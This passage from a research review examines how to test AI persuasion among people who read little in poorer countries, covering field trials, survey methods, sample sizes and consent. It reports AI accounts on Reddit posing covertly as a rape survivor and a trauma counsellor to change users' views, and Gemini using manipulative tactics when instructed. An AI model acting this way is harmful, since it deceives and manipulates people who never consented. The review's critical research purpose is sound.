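The dollar figures apply only to the United States because they rest on advertising prices from the 2024 US election, American panel fees and Americans' opinions on US policies. In Kenya or Pakistan, adverts might be cheaper, while mobile data could cost users more. Phone calls might also reach a larger share of people than Meta adverts did, since more than 17% of citizens responded to the politicians' automated calls in Pakistan.

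### A covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to study AI persuasion outside the crowdworker setting. In *Can AI Change Your View?*, they report posting AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to dispute it. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team's accounts replied to 1,061 posts without revealing that an AI had written the replies.

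| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 17% |
| AI that also had the user's inferred age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| AI trained on the forum's successful comments | 9% |
| Ordinary human users | 3% |

The result shows that an AI can change minds when nobody is paying people to read its arguments. But the researchers randomized only the type of AI comment, so the comparison with human users is less reliable. They also discarded posts that users later deleted, leaving 478 posts. Above all, the users had asked for counterarguments and could debate in written English, so the experiment studied people outside paid panels but still not people who read little.

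The researchers wrote that their university's ethics committee had approved the study and that they had checked every comment for harmful content. When they disclosed the experiment in 2025, the forum's moderators objected that users had not consented to psychological manipulation. Some of the AI accounts had used invented identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The university warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish the paper.

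Researchers would have even more reason to avoid this design in places where rumours have led to lynchings. Badrinathan and Chauchard urge researchers there to look for harm that could occur between exposing people to a falsehood and correcting it, and to keep watching for harm long after a study ends.

### Field experiments on phones

Misinformation researchers have run longer experiments with volunteers who knew they were in a study. Most of these experiments tested ways to protect people from misinformation or limit what they saw, so we learn more from them about winning attention than about how strong an AI's arguments are.

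| Place | Length | Participants | What the researchers changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six months | 8,947 enrolled | Sent fact-checks by WhatsApp | Discernment rose 0.06 standard deviations among people with a paid incentive |
| Uttar Pradesh, India | Ten weeks | 1,301 | Sent digests of fact-checks through an app | Belief in false claims fell 11 points, and in true claims 4 |
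| Brazil | Three weeks | Over 700 | Turned off automatic WhatsApp media | People recalled fewer rumours, with no average change in belief |
| Brazil, India and South Africa | Four weeks | 2,220 | Limited WhatsApp media or time | Exposure fell, with no change in the accuracy of beliefs |

In the South African trial, which Badrinathan and Chauchard review, Bowles and colleagues worked with the fact-checking organization Africa Check. Every two weeks, participants received three fact-checks, either as one-sentence summaries with links or as a podcast of four to eight minutes. Most could also earn more by answering questions about the fact-checks in a monthly quiz, while the others took a quiz on popular culture.

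The effect depended on the incentive. People given the fact-check quiz became slightly better at telling true stories from false ones, and more sceptical of conspiracy theories that the fact-checks had not covered. People given the popular-culture quiz received the same messages but improved little. Participants followed only about 11% of the links. A test that pays people to read the messages would therefore have overstated the effect of simply sending them.

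The short texts improved discernment as much as a podcast that expressed sympathy for people taken in by rumours, and more than the other podcasts. This is a reason not to assume that audio always works better, although 89% of participants had secondary education and all understood English, so the texts took them little effort to read. Recipients of the texts also became more favourable toward the government and reported following more COVID-19 guidance. Brief messages can therefore shift political attitudes in daily life, at least when people have a reason to read them.

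The Indian trial came closer to persuasion. *Learning to Detect Fake News* describes how Garg and Monika Yadav recruited people through Facebook and sent them nine digests through an app the two had built. Two digests included stories and background on the false claims that Muslims were overtaking Hindus in number and luring Hindu women into marriage. Recipients were 13 percentage points more likely to know that the two groups' birth rates were converging. Their support for laws based on these fears fell by 4 points, and they donated more to help interfaith couples facing false accusations.

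Knowledge changed about three times as much as policy support. A persuasion test that measures only factual knowledge could therefore overstate how much people's political views would change. The digests also made people doubt some true news. People became more sceptical in general at once, but they were better at telling true news from false only by the final survey.

In *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) instead reduced people's exposure to media on WhatsApp. Before Brazil's 2022 election, they paid some users to stop images, videos and audio from downloading automatically and to avoid opening them. This reduced recall of false rumours by 0.38 standard deviations, according to the team's summary, CSMaP's *Does Reducing Exposure to Image and Video Content on Messaging Apps Reduce...* On average, these users were no less likely to believe the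 rumours when researchers showed them the rumours.

That average again combined opposite changes. People who usually received political content several times a day got better at identifying false rumours, while those who rarely received any got worse. *Deactivation Experiments* (Ventura and Tucker, 2025), a set of slides on the three-country follow-up, reports that less exposure again did not change the accuracy of beliefs.

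These trials lowered the first term of the exposure formula and the total barely changed, which suggests that a few weeks of ordinary rumours have a small effect on belief. However, a forwarded video is a much weaker treatment than a ten-minute argument with an AI, and people may have heard the same rumours elsewhere.

Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2024) ran a trial on Facebook Messenger with about 15,000 users in Kenya and Nigeria. Asking people to think about accuracy reduced their intention to share false COVID-19 posts by about 2 percentage points, while warning flags had no detectable effect. The trial used a real messaging service but measured what people said they would share, not what they later sent to friends.

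### AI chatbots outside rich countries

Chatbots can have larger effects when they help people do something they already want to do, as the Chinese vaccination trial suggested. It is less clear whether their arguments about contested claims have lasting effects.

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. Everyone saw real photographs with true or false captions. One group then discussed the claims with an AI that asked questions about the picture, the source and the evidence before giving its verdict. Other groups got a written explanation, a set of links or no correction.

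The chatbot improved discernment the most at first, by 0.097 standard deviations, and all three kinds of correction reduced people's willingness to share false claims. A week later, without the chatbot, the advantage was gone, and the discernment of people who had used it had declined relative to the control group's. In India, this happened even on claims the chatbot had never discussed. The researchers suspect that people had come to trust the chatbot's verdict without learning how to check a claim.

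This was an online survey, not a field trial, so it does not show whether Indians would choose to use such a chatbot. About 98% of those assigned to the chatbot in India exchanged at least one message with it, whereas only 0.9% had a real exchange after seeing the American advert.

People may know about a chatbot without using it in everyday life. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) reports interviews with 20 community health workers in rural India. Nineteen knew of ASHA Saheli, a WhatsApp chatbot that answers clinical questions, but few actively used it. One worker said they lacked the money to use WhatsApp for passing on information. A messaging platform's rules and prices can also limit exposure to messages. *Window-Aware Scheduling for Health Messaging under Platform Delivery Constraints* (2026) addresses when a Nigerian chatbot for mothers can send messages.

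Two of the Indian health workers also proposed playing the AI's voice to a resistant relative during a home visit. The family would then hear the argument from a machine, but in the presence of a health worker they knew. If the family changed their minds, a test in which a participant talks to a chatbot alone would not have predicted it. A family that distrusts the health worker might instead dismiss the recording.

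### When other people respond

The reactions of friends and relatives can matter as much as the original message. In an earlier experiment, Badrinathan and Chauchard found that replies as simple as "I don't think that's true" corrected false beliefs in Indian group chats. Longer, more detailed replies did not consistently work better.

This differs from the British finding that AI persuades people more when it supplies more facts. Both findings can be true if people treat a friend's doubt as evidence, or if it signals that they would look foolish for believing the claim. Either way, an AI's long list of facts might persuade people much less after a friend or relative briefly expresses doubt. But the experiment tested corrections of rumours online, so nobody has shown that such doubt would counteract an AI's argument among people who rarely read.

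Groups can also strengthen persuasion. Badrinathan and Chauchard describe an experiment in which Carney (2022) assigned people to join political parties' existing WhatsApp groups during an election. Membership affected their political attitudes, but it also increased their political knowledge and helped them tell true news from false. A campaign that placed an AI in such a group would reach people who had already agreed to listen, and other members could repeat its points.

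Group identity may determine which arguments people accept. Badrinathan and Chauchard cite research in Côte d'Ivoire by Gottlieb, Adida and Moussa (2022) on people who believe misinformation out of group loyalty rather than because they are bad at judging news. A treatment that targets empathy may work better for them than one that teaches them to spot falsehoods. Other studies in their review found that corrections could work better when they matched a person's religion, ethnicity or party. This research concerns correcting falsehoods, but it gives a reason to doubt that an AI's facts would have the same effect regardless of who appeared to be speaking.

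### What a one-to-one test leaves out

A standard persuasion test records one person's opinion just after a private conversation. This is a poor match for a household with one phone, where several people may hear a call and discuss it over dinner, or for the Brazilian villages where one person brings voice messages back for everyone.

Invented numbers show how discussion could change the result. Suppose a call moves the person who answers by 8 points. Half the time, a relative objects, and the objection undoes half of the change. The average effect on the listener is then

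$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 4 = 6 \text{ points}$$

If the listener also repeats the argument to two relatives, who move 2 points each, the household's opinions shift by 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 points in total. The private test would have recorded 8 points, which is more than the listener's own shift of 6 but less than the household's total. Similarly, parents in Bihar became better at judging health claims after their children took a course.

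Sharing can also distort an experiment's results. Suppose a persuasive call moves each person who hears it by 8 points. If a quarter of the control group overhears the call, the control group rises by 2 points on average, and the measured treatment effect is 6 points instead of 8.

Someone else may also decide who hears the message. According to Digital Empowerment Foundation's *Rural Fact Checkers for Community Narrative Report* (2025), many families in rural India believe that digital tools will corrupt women's morals, which limits women's ability to attend training. A husband or mother-in-law who controls the phone could keep all of an AI's arguments from a woman, or choose which ones to play to her.

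## How to test persuasion among people who read little

Participants in the usual persuasion test have to read a consent form, type out their views and rate their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. People who read little couldn't do this, so researchers would have to change nearly every step, and some of the changes could affect the result. Phone access is another obstacle for women, because a husband who controls the household phone also decides whether his wife can take part.

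### Why the usual questions fail

In *The utility and validity of pain intensity rating scales* (Pathak, Sharma and Jensen, 2018), 202 adults in Nepal rated their pain on four scales. About 60% had five years of schooling or less. An interviewer explained each scale aloud, up to three times. An answer counted as wrong if, for example, the person gave two ratings or rated their worst pain below their average pain.

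| Scale | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 10 | 64% |
| A marker that slides along a line | 33% |
| Six phrases, from "no pain" to "very severe" | 24% |
| Six drawings of faces | 18% |

The 64% figure overstates the problem, because the most common mistake was to give a range such as "1–2", which a researcher could average. But 26% of people could not answer at all on the number scale, and 26% could not on the sliding line, compared with 6% for the phrases. On every scale, people with less schooling made more mistakes. Most participants were hospital patients rating pain, which is probably easier to turn into a number than an opinion on farm subsidies.

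Using drawings as response scales does not always help. *Collecting quantitative experimental data from a non-WEIRD population* describes research in rural Sierra Leone that used a picture of stairs as the scale. Many participants abandoned it after a few questions and answered yes or no. Others pointed only to the top or bottom step, or to a step that contradicted what they were saying. Negative statements caused the most confusion. Google DeepMind's three-country study ended with several negative statements, such as "I do not know how AI technology can help me."

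Sliders can cause trouble even for internet users. In *Sliders for the Smart*, Funke, Reips and Thomas (2011) randomly gave 779 web survey participants either sliders or buttons. With sliders, 5.1% quit, compared with 0.8% with buttons. The difference was statistically significant only among people without a degree, but too few graduates quit to show whether sliders affect them less. The experiment also used software from 2001, and modern touchscreens may be easier to use.

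A bad response scale can hide part of a persuasion effect. If a fifth of people point to answers at random, a true effect of 8 points will look like 6.4. It would be safer to ask aloud in two steps, first whether the person agrees, disagrees or feels unsure, and then, if they have a view, whether it is strong or weak. Researchers can still score the five possible answers as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points.

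Writing requirements exclude people before they are assigned to groups. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues lost only 1.7% to 3.5% of participants after assignment. But these participants had already passed a writing test, so the low dropout rate is weak evidence of how many members of the public could have finished.

### Agreement, politeness and privacy

Agreement bias is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of survey answers across Europe, cites evidence that this bias is more common among older and less educated people and can create false differences between countries. In *The way we remember and report*, sub-Saharan African participants scored higher than Western Europeans on every part of a questionnaire about cultural values, even individualism, and the researchers suspected agreement bias. Whether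 phone surveys make the problem worse is unclear. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* cites some research that found more agreement by phone than face to face, and some that found no difference.

Agreement bias, like other rating habits, mostly cancels out in a treatment effect, but someone who already agrees with every statement can't show an increase in agreement.

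The wish to please an interviewer is a bigger threat, because people who have just heard an argument know which answer the caller wants. If persuasion truly moves opinion by $\Delta$ points and politeness adds $d$, then

$$\text{measured effect} = \Delta + d$$

If the true effect were 5 points and politeness added 3, the measured effect would be 8 points. Researchers could reduce this bias by having a different person ask the questions, without knowing which call the participant heard. This works better than having the AI argue for a policy in half the calls and against it in the other half, which would not solve the problem because polite people would side with the caller each time. Researchers could also add a group in which the caller states a preference but gives no arguments. The shift in that group would give a rough estimate of $d$.

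A machine could ask the questions instead. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) cites research suggesting that people answer sensitive questions with less bias when no human interviewer is involved. It also cites an older study in which 24% of people quit an automated call, compared with 2% when the caller was human. AI interviewers may hold people's attention better. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, reports early evidence that most people are at least as comfortable talking to an AI as to a human, but says this needs more research.

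When participants share a phone, a relative may listen in or even answer for them. Few of the pupils who took the four-month course in Bihar had their own phone. Indian research on reproductive health finds that women avoid discussing their decisions because they fear their husbands and what others will think. Researchers could lend people a phone with earphones, or let them answer by pressing keys so that an eavesdropper wouldn't learn their answers. It is not clear how much being overheard changes people's answers about an AI's arguments.

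### A survey of 315 rural women

*Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, June 2026) tested which survey methods keep women with little schooling answering. Maurya surveyed 315 married women in four rural districts of Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, of whom 38% had no formal schooling and 44% had only primary education. All the women got the same ten questions, which began with age and education and moved on to periods, contraception and who decides whether to have another child.

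| Method | Women | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Paper interview | 60 | 46% |
| Web form | 60 | 51% |
| Voice through a web page | 45 | 68% |
| Voice by phone | 60 | 74% |
| Respectful AI agent by phone | 45 | 83% |
| Respectful agent with local dialect and listening sounds | 45 | 89% |

The respectful agent spoke more slowly, reassured women who hesitated and reminded them that they could skip any question. The last version added local forms of address and murmurs such as "hmm", but its lead over the simpler agent was not statistically significant.

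Reading difficulty can't explain the poor result for paper, because a local volunteer read those questions aloud. The women may have been more willing to discuss contraception with a machine than with someone from the area. If so, voice did better partly because it was more private.

The study assigned methods by logistics rather than at random, and each of its 21 volunteers used one method with 15 women. Only three or four volunteers used each method, so a friendly volunteer or a more talkative village could have raised its score. Maurya found no significant differences between volunteers using the same method, but with so few volunteers the check could easily have missed some. Getting more answers also doesn't necessarily mean getting better ones, since a reassuring agent may simply get more answers given out of politeness.

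The study did not involve persuasion, but its falling response rate matters for persuasion tests. Across all methods, 91% of the women answered the third question and only 27% answered the tenth. Later questions were more intimate, which probably explains some of the decline. Still, researchers should ask for participants' opinions soon after the persuasive call. If a long call drives away people who dislike the argument, the answers of those who remain will make it look more persuasive than it was.

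*Validating AI Voice Agent Methodologies for Behavioral Data Collection in Kenya*, a slide presentation from the developer of a voice agent, describes a planned study that would randomly assign 800 people to human or AI callers. The study would check for answers given out of politeness and ask participants whether the call felt private. The slides give no results.

### Simulated participants

Having a second AI play the person being persuaded would avoid all these difficulties, but the persuading AI may behave differently with simulated people than with real ones. In Google DeepMind's study, Gemini, when instructed to manipulate, used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies to simulated people, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real people.

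Akbulut and colleagues think the simulated people probably behaved differently from real ones. But they could also prompt the model more aggressively when no human would see its replies, so the gap between simulated and real people may not come entirely from the simulation. The simulated people varied only in how much they knew and how readily they resisted. Some were told that they tended to accept the AI's advice, so an experiment that measured how far they changed their minds would largely measure the effect of that instruction.

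Simulating demographic groups has not solved the problem. In *Persuasion at Play*, Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas (2025) had language models judge news claims while playing people who were rural, urban, young, old, male or female, then compared the answers with those of real people. The best model's judgements had a correlation of 0.41 with human ones, and the other two models had correlations of 0.12 and 0.03. The human sample had only two people per group and another two as controls. Rural humans and rural characters were both less accurate than urban ones, but two people can't show how rural people in general respond. The humans had also read arguments written by AI, while the models had read arguments written by humans.

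Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Persuasion Simulations with Cultural and Speaker-Specific Information*, simulated conversations between people from eight countries, including Bangladesh and Turkey. When the characters could choose their own position, about 70% took the one that prevailed in their country's survey data. This figure describes the positions they took. It doesn't show that they would change their minds as much as real Bangladeshis or Turks, which the study did not check. The system also flagged statements that conflicted with a country's typical views and had the model rewrite them. That may make the characters recognizably typical of their country, but it removes dissenters, who may be the easiest or hardest to persuade.

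A simulation is valid for this purpose only if it predicts treatment effects in real people. Researchers could publish its predictions for several messages and groups, then run the experiments. The simulation would also have to beat a simple forecast, such as assuming everyone responds like the panel. To test how well it predicts groups without data, researchers could build the simulation without one group's results and then use it to predict them. Success would make predictions for similar groups more believable, but people who have never used the internet may differ from every group in the data. Some of them would have to take part in an experiment before anyone could trust a simulation of them.

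Until then, simulated participants are useful for rehearsal. They can expose a confusing script or a dangerous reply before a real person hears it.

### A design that separates the explanations

Researchers could recruit people at home and use a short reading test to group them, without excluding anyone. They would randomly assign people who read comfortably to a typed or spoken conversation with an AI, and give everyone who can't follow a written text a spoken one. Within each combination of reading level and format, they would also randomize whether the AI argued for a position or discussed something neutral.

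This gives three treatment effects. The table shows how different results would bear on the rival explanations, using invented numbers.

| Readers, typed | Readers, spoken | Non-readers, spoken | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 8 points | 8 points | Panel results carry over once people can follow the argument |
| 8 points | 4 points | 4 points | Speech persuades less, whoever is listening |
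| 8 points | 8 points | 14 points | Tests on readers understate the effect on non-readers |
| 8 points | 8 points | 3 points | Tests on readers overstate it |

Comparing the first two columns isolates the effect of the medium, because readers were assigned to speech at random. Comparing the last two holds the medium constant but does not isolate the effect of reading ability, since non-readers may also be older, poorer or less used to phones. Researchers should measure these differences, along with digital literacy. They should also ask everyone to recall the main argument, which would show whether a small effect came from not following the call or from not being persuaded by it. They should keep people who recall nothing in the analysis, because dropping them would hide one reason the effect might be small.

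Participants should hear the argument in the language they use at home, though bilingual participants could be randomly assigned to that language or the national one. Running the typed version on the same issue with an online panel in the same country would connect the results to existing research. Repeating the whole design in Britain, including with adults who read poorly, would help separate the effect of reading ability from the effect of country.

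### How many people the test needs

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and researchers want 80% power, meaning that they would detect a true effect of a given size four times out of five. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each of two groups is about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8 \times 25}{\text{effect}}\right)^2$$

The 2.8 is the sum of the usual allowances for false alarms (1.96) and missed effects (0.84). For an 8-point effect, $n$ is about 153 per group, so the experiment needs 306 people.

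Testing whether two populations respond differently is much harder. It takes four groups, a persuasive and a neutral one in each population, and the difference between two effects combines the uncertainty of all four. The 2 in the formula becomes a 4:

$$n = 4\left(\frac{2.8 \times 25}{4}\right)^2 = 1{,}225$$

Detecting a 4-point difference between the effects therefore takes about 4,900 people, 16 times as many as detecting a single 8-point effect. The full design has six groups, so it would need about 7,350. If researchers settled for detecting an 8-point difference, such as non-readers moving 16 points and readers 8, the six groups would need only about 1,840 people in total.

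Noisy answers increase the number of people needed. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* notes that habitually choosing extreme answers increases the standard deviation. If the standard deviation rose from 25 to 30 points, the simple experiment would need 221 people per group instead of 153. Also asking people's opinions beforehand can reduce the number needed. If ratings before and after had a correlation of 0.7, the 4,900 would fall to about 2,500. People who point at random would weaken that correlation, so a clearer question could save thousands of interviews.

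Overhearing may force researchers to assign whole villages to the same kind of call. People in one village tend to resemble each other, so 20 neighbours provide less information than 20 people from different places. With $m$ people per village, the required sample grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of all variation in opinion that lies between villages. The table assumes 20 people per village, with everyone in a village in the same experimental group.

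| Variation between villages | Multiplier | People needed to detect an 8-point effect | People needed to detect a 4-point difference between effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 306 | 4,900 |
| 2% | 1.38 | 422 | 6,762 |
| 5% | 1.95 | 597 | 9,555 |
| 10% | 2.90 | 887 | 14,210 |

At 5%, the simple experiment needs about 30 villages and the comparison of effects needs about 478. The last column applies to a comparison of speech with text in separate villages. Comparing readers with non-readers from the same villages would take fewer people, because much of what neighbours share would cancel out.

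Assigning individuals instead of whole villages may not reduce the number of participants much. If overhearing cut the measured effect from 8 points to 6, detecting it would take about 544 people, close to the 597 needed with whole villages, and the estimate would still be too low. Earphones and one participant per household might be enough for a short call about a dull subject. For subjects people are likely to discuss, assigning whole villages is better.

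### Consent, correction and the risk of violence

People who can't read can still give informed consent. In Nepal, Pathak and colleagues had a witness sign for participants who could not read or write. A persuasion study could play a short explanation in the local language, ask participants to repeat it in their own words, and then record their agreement. If a participant uses a relative's phone, the relative should not be able to consent for the participant.

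The explanation should say that the caller is a machine. The 315 women in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar gave spoken consent, but nobody told them that the voice was an AI, partly because explaining this properly might have required training. The study had no formal approval from an ethics board. Withholding this information is even harder to justify when the call is meant to persuade. Telling people may weaken the effect, as warnings did in the United States, so the persuasive and neutral groups should hear the same explanation.

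Participants also need a correction they can understand. Google DeepMind ended its experiments with a video, written text and a compulsory quiz. For people who read little, an interviewer could correct false claims aloud before leaving and check that the person had understood. This is harder with a live AI, which may make false claims that nobody planned. Researchers could have someone listen to each call, or use recorded arguments they had already fact-checked.

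Correcting participants immediately makes it hard to measure how long persuasion lasts, because a follow-up a month later would also measure the effect of the correction. Researchers could avoid this problem by using accurate arguments about a question on which reasonable people disagree. They could then leave any change in opinion uncorrected for a month, as long as participants knew they had heard only one side.

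Even if a participant agrees to hear a planted rumour, it can harm people who never consented, such as the neighbours who hear it next and the person it accuses. Where rumours have led to lynchings, researchers can't rely on a correction reaching everyone who heard the rumour, so a test there should not invent claims about religious groups, crimes, kidnappings or elections. It could use a choice between two savings plans or a question about local road spending, although persuasion on these subjects may not predict persuasion on more dangerous ones.

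An ethics committee in the country should review the study, together with people who know the villages and can veto a topic. Maurya's volunteers consulted community health workers about which voice and forms of address to use. Health workers like these could also tell researchers which rumours are already circulating and which families are in dispute, as long as the workers know that the caller will be an AI. The researchers should agree in advance on what would stop the study, and keep a local contact in each village after the calls end.
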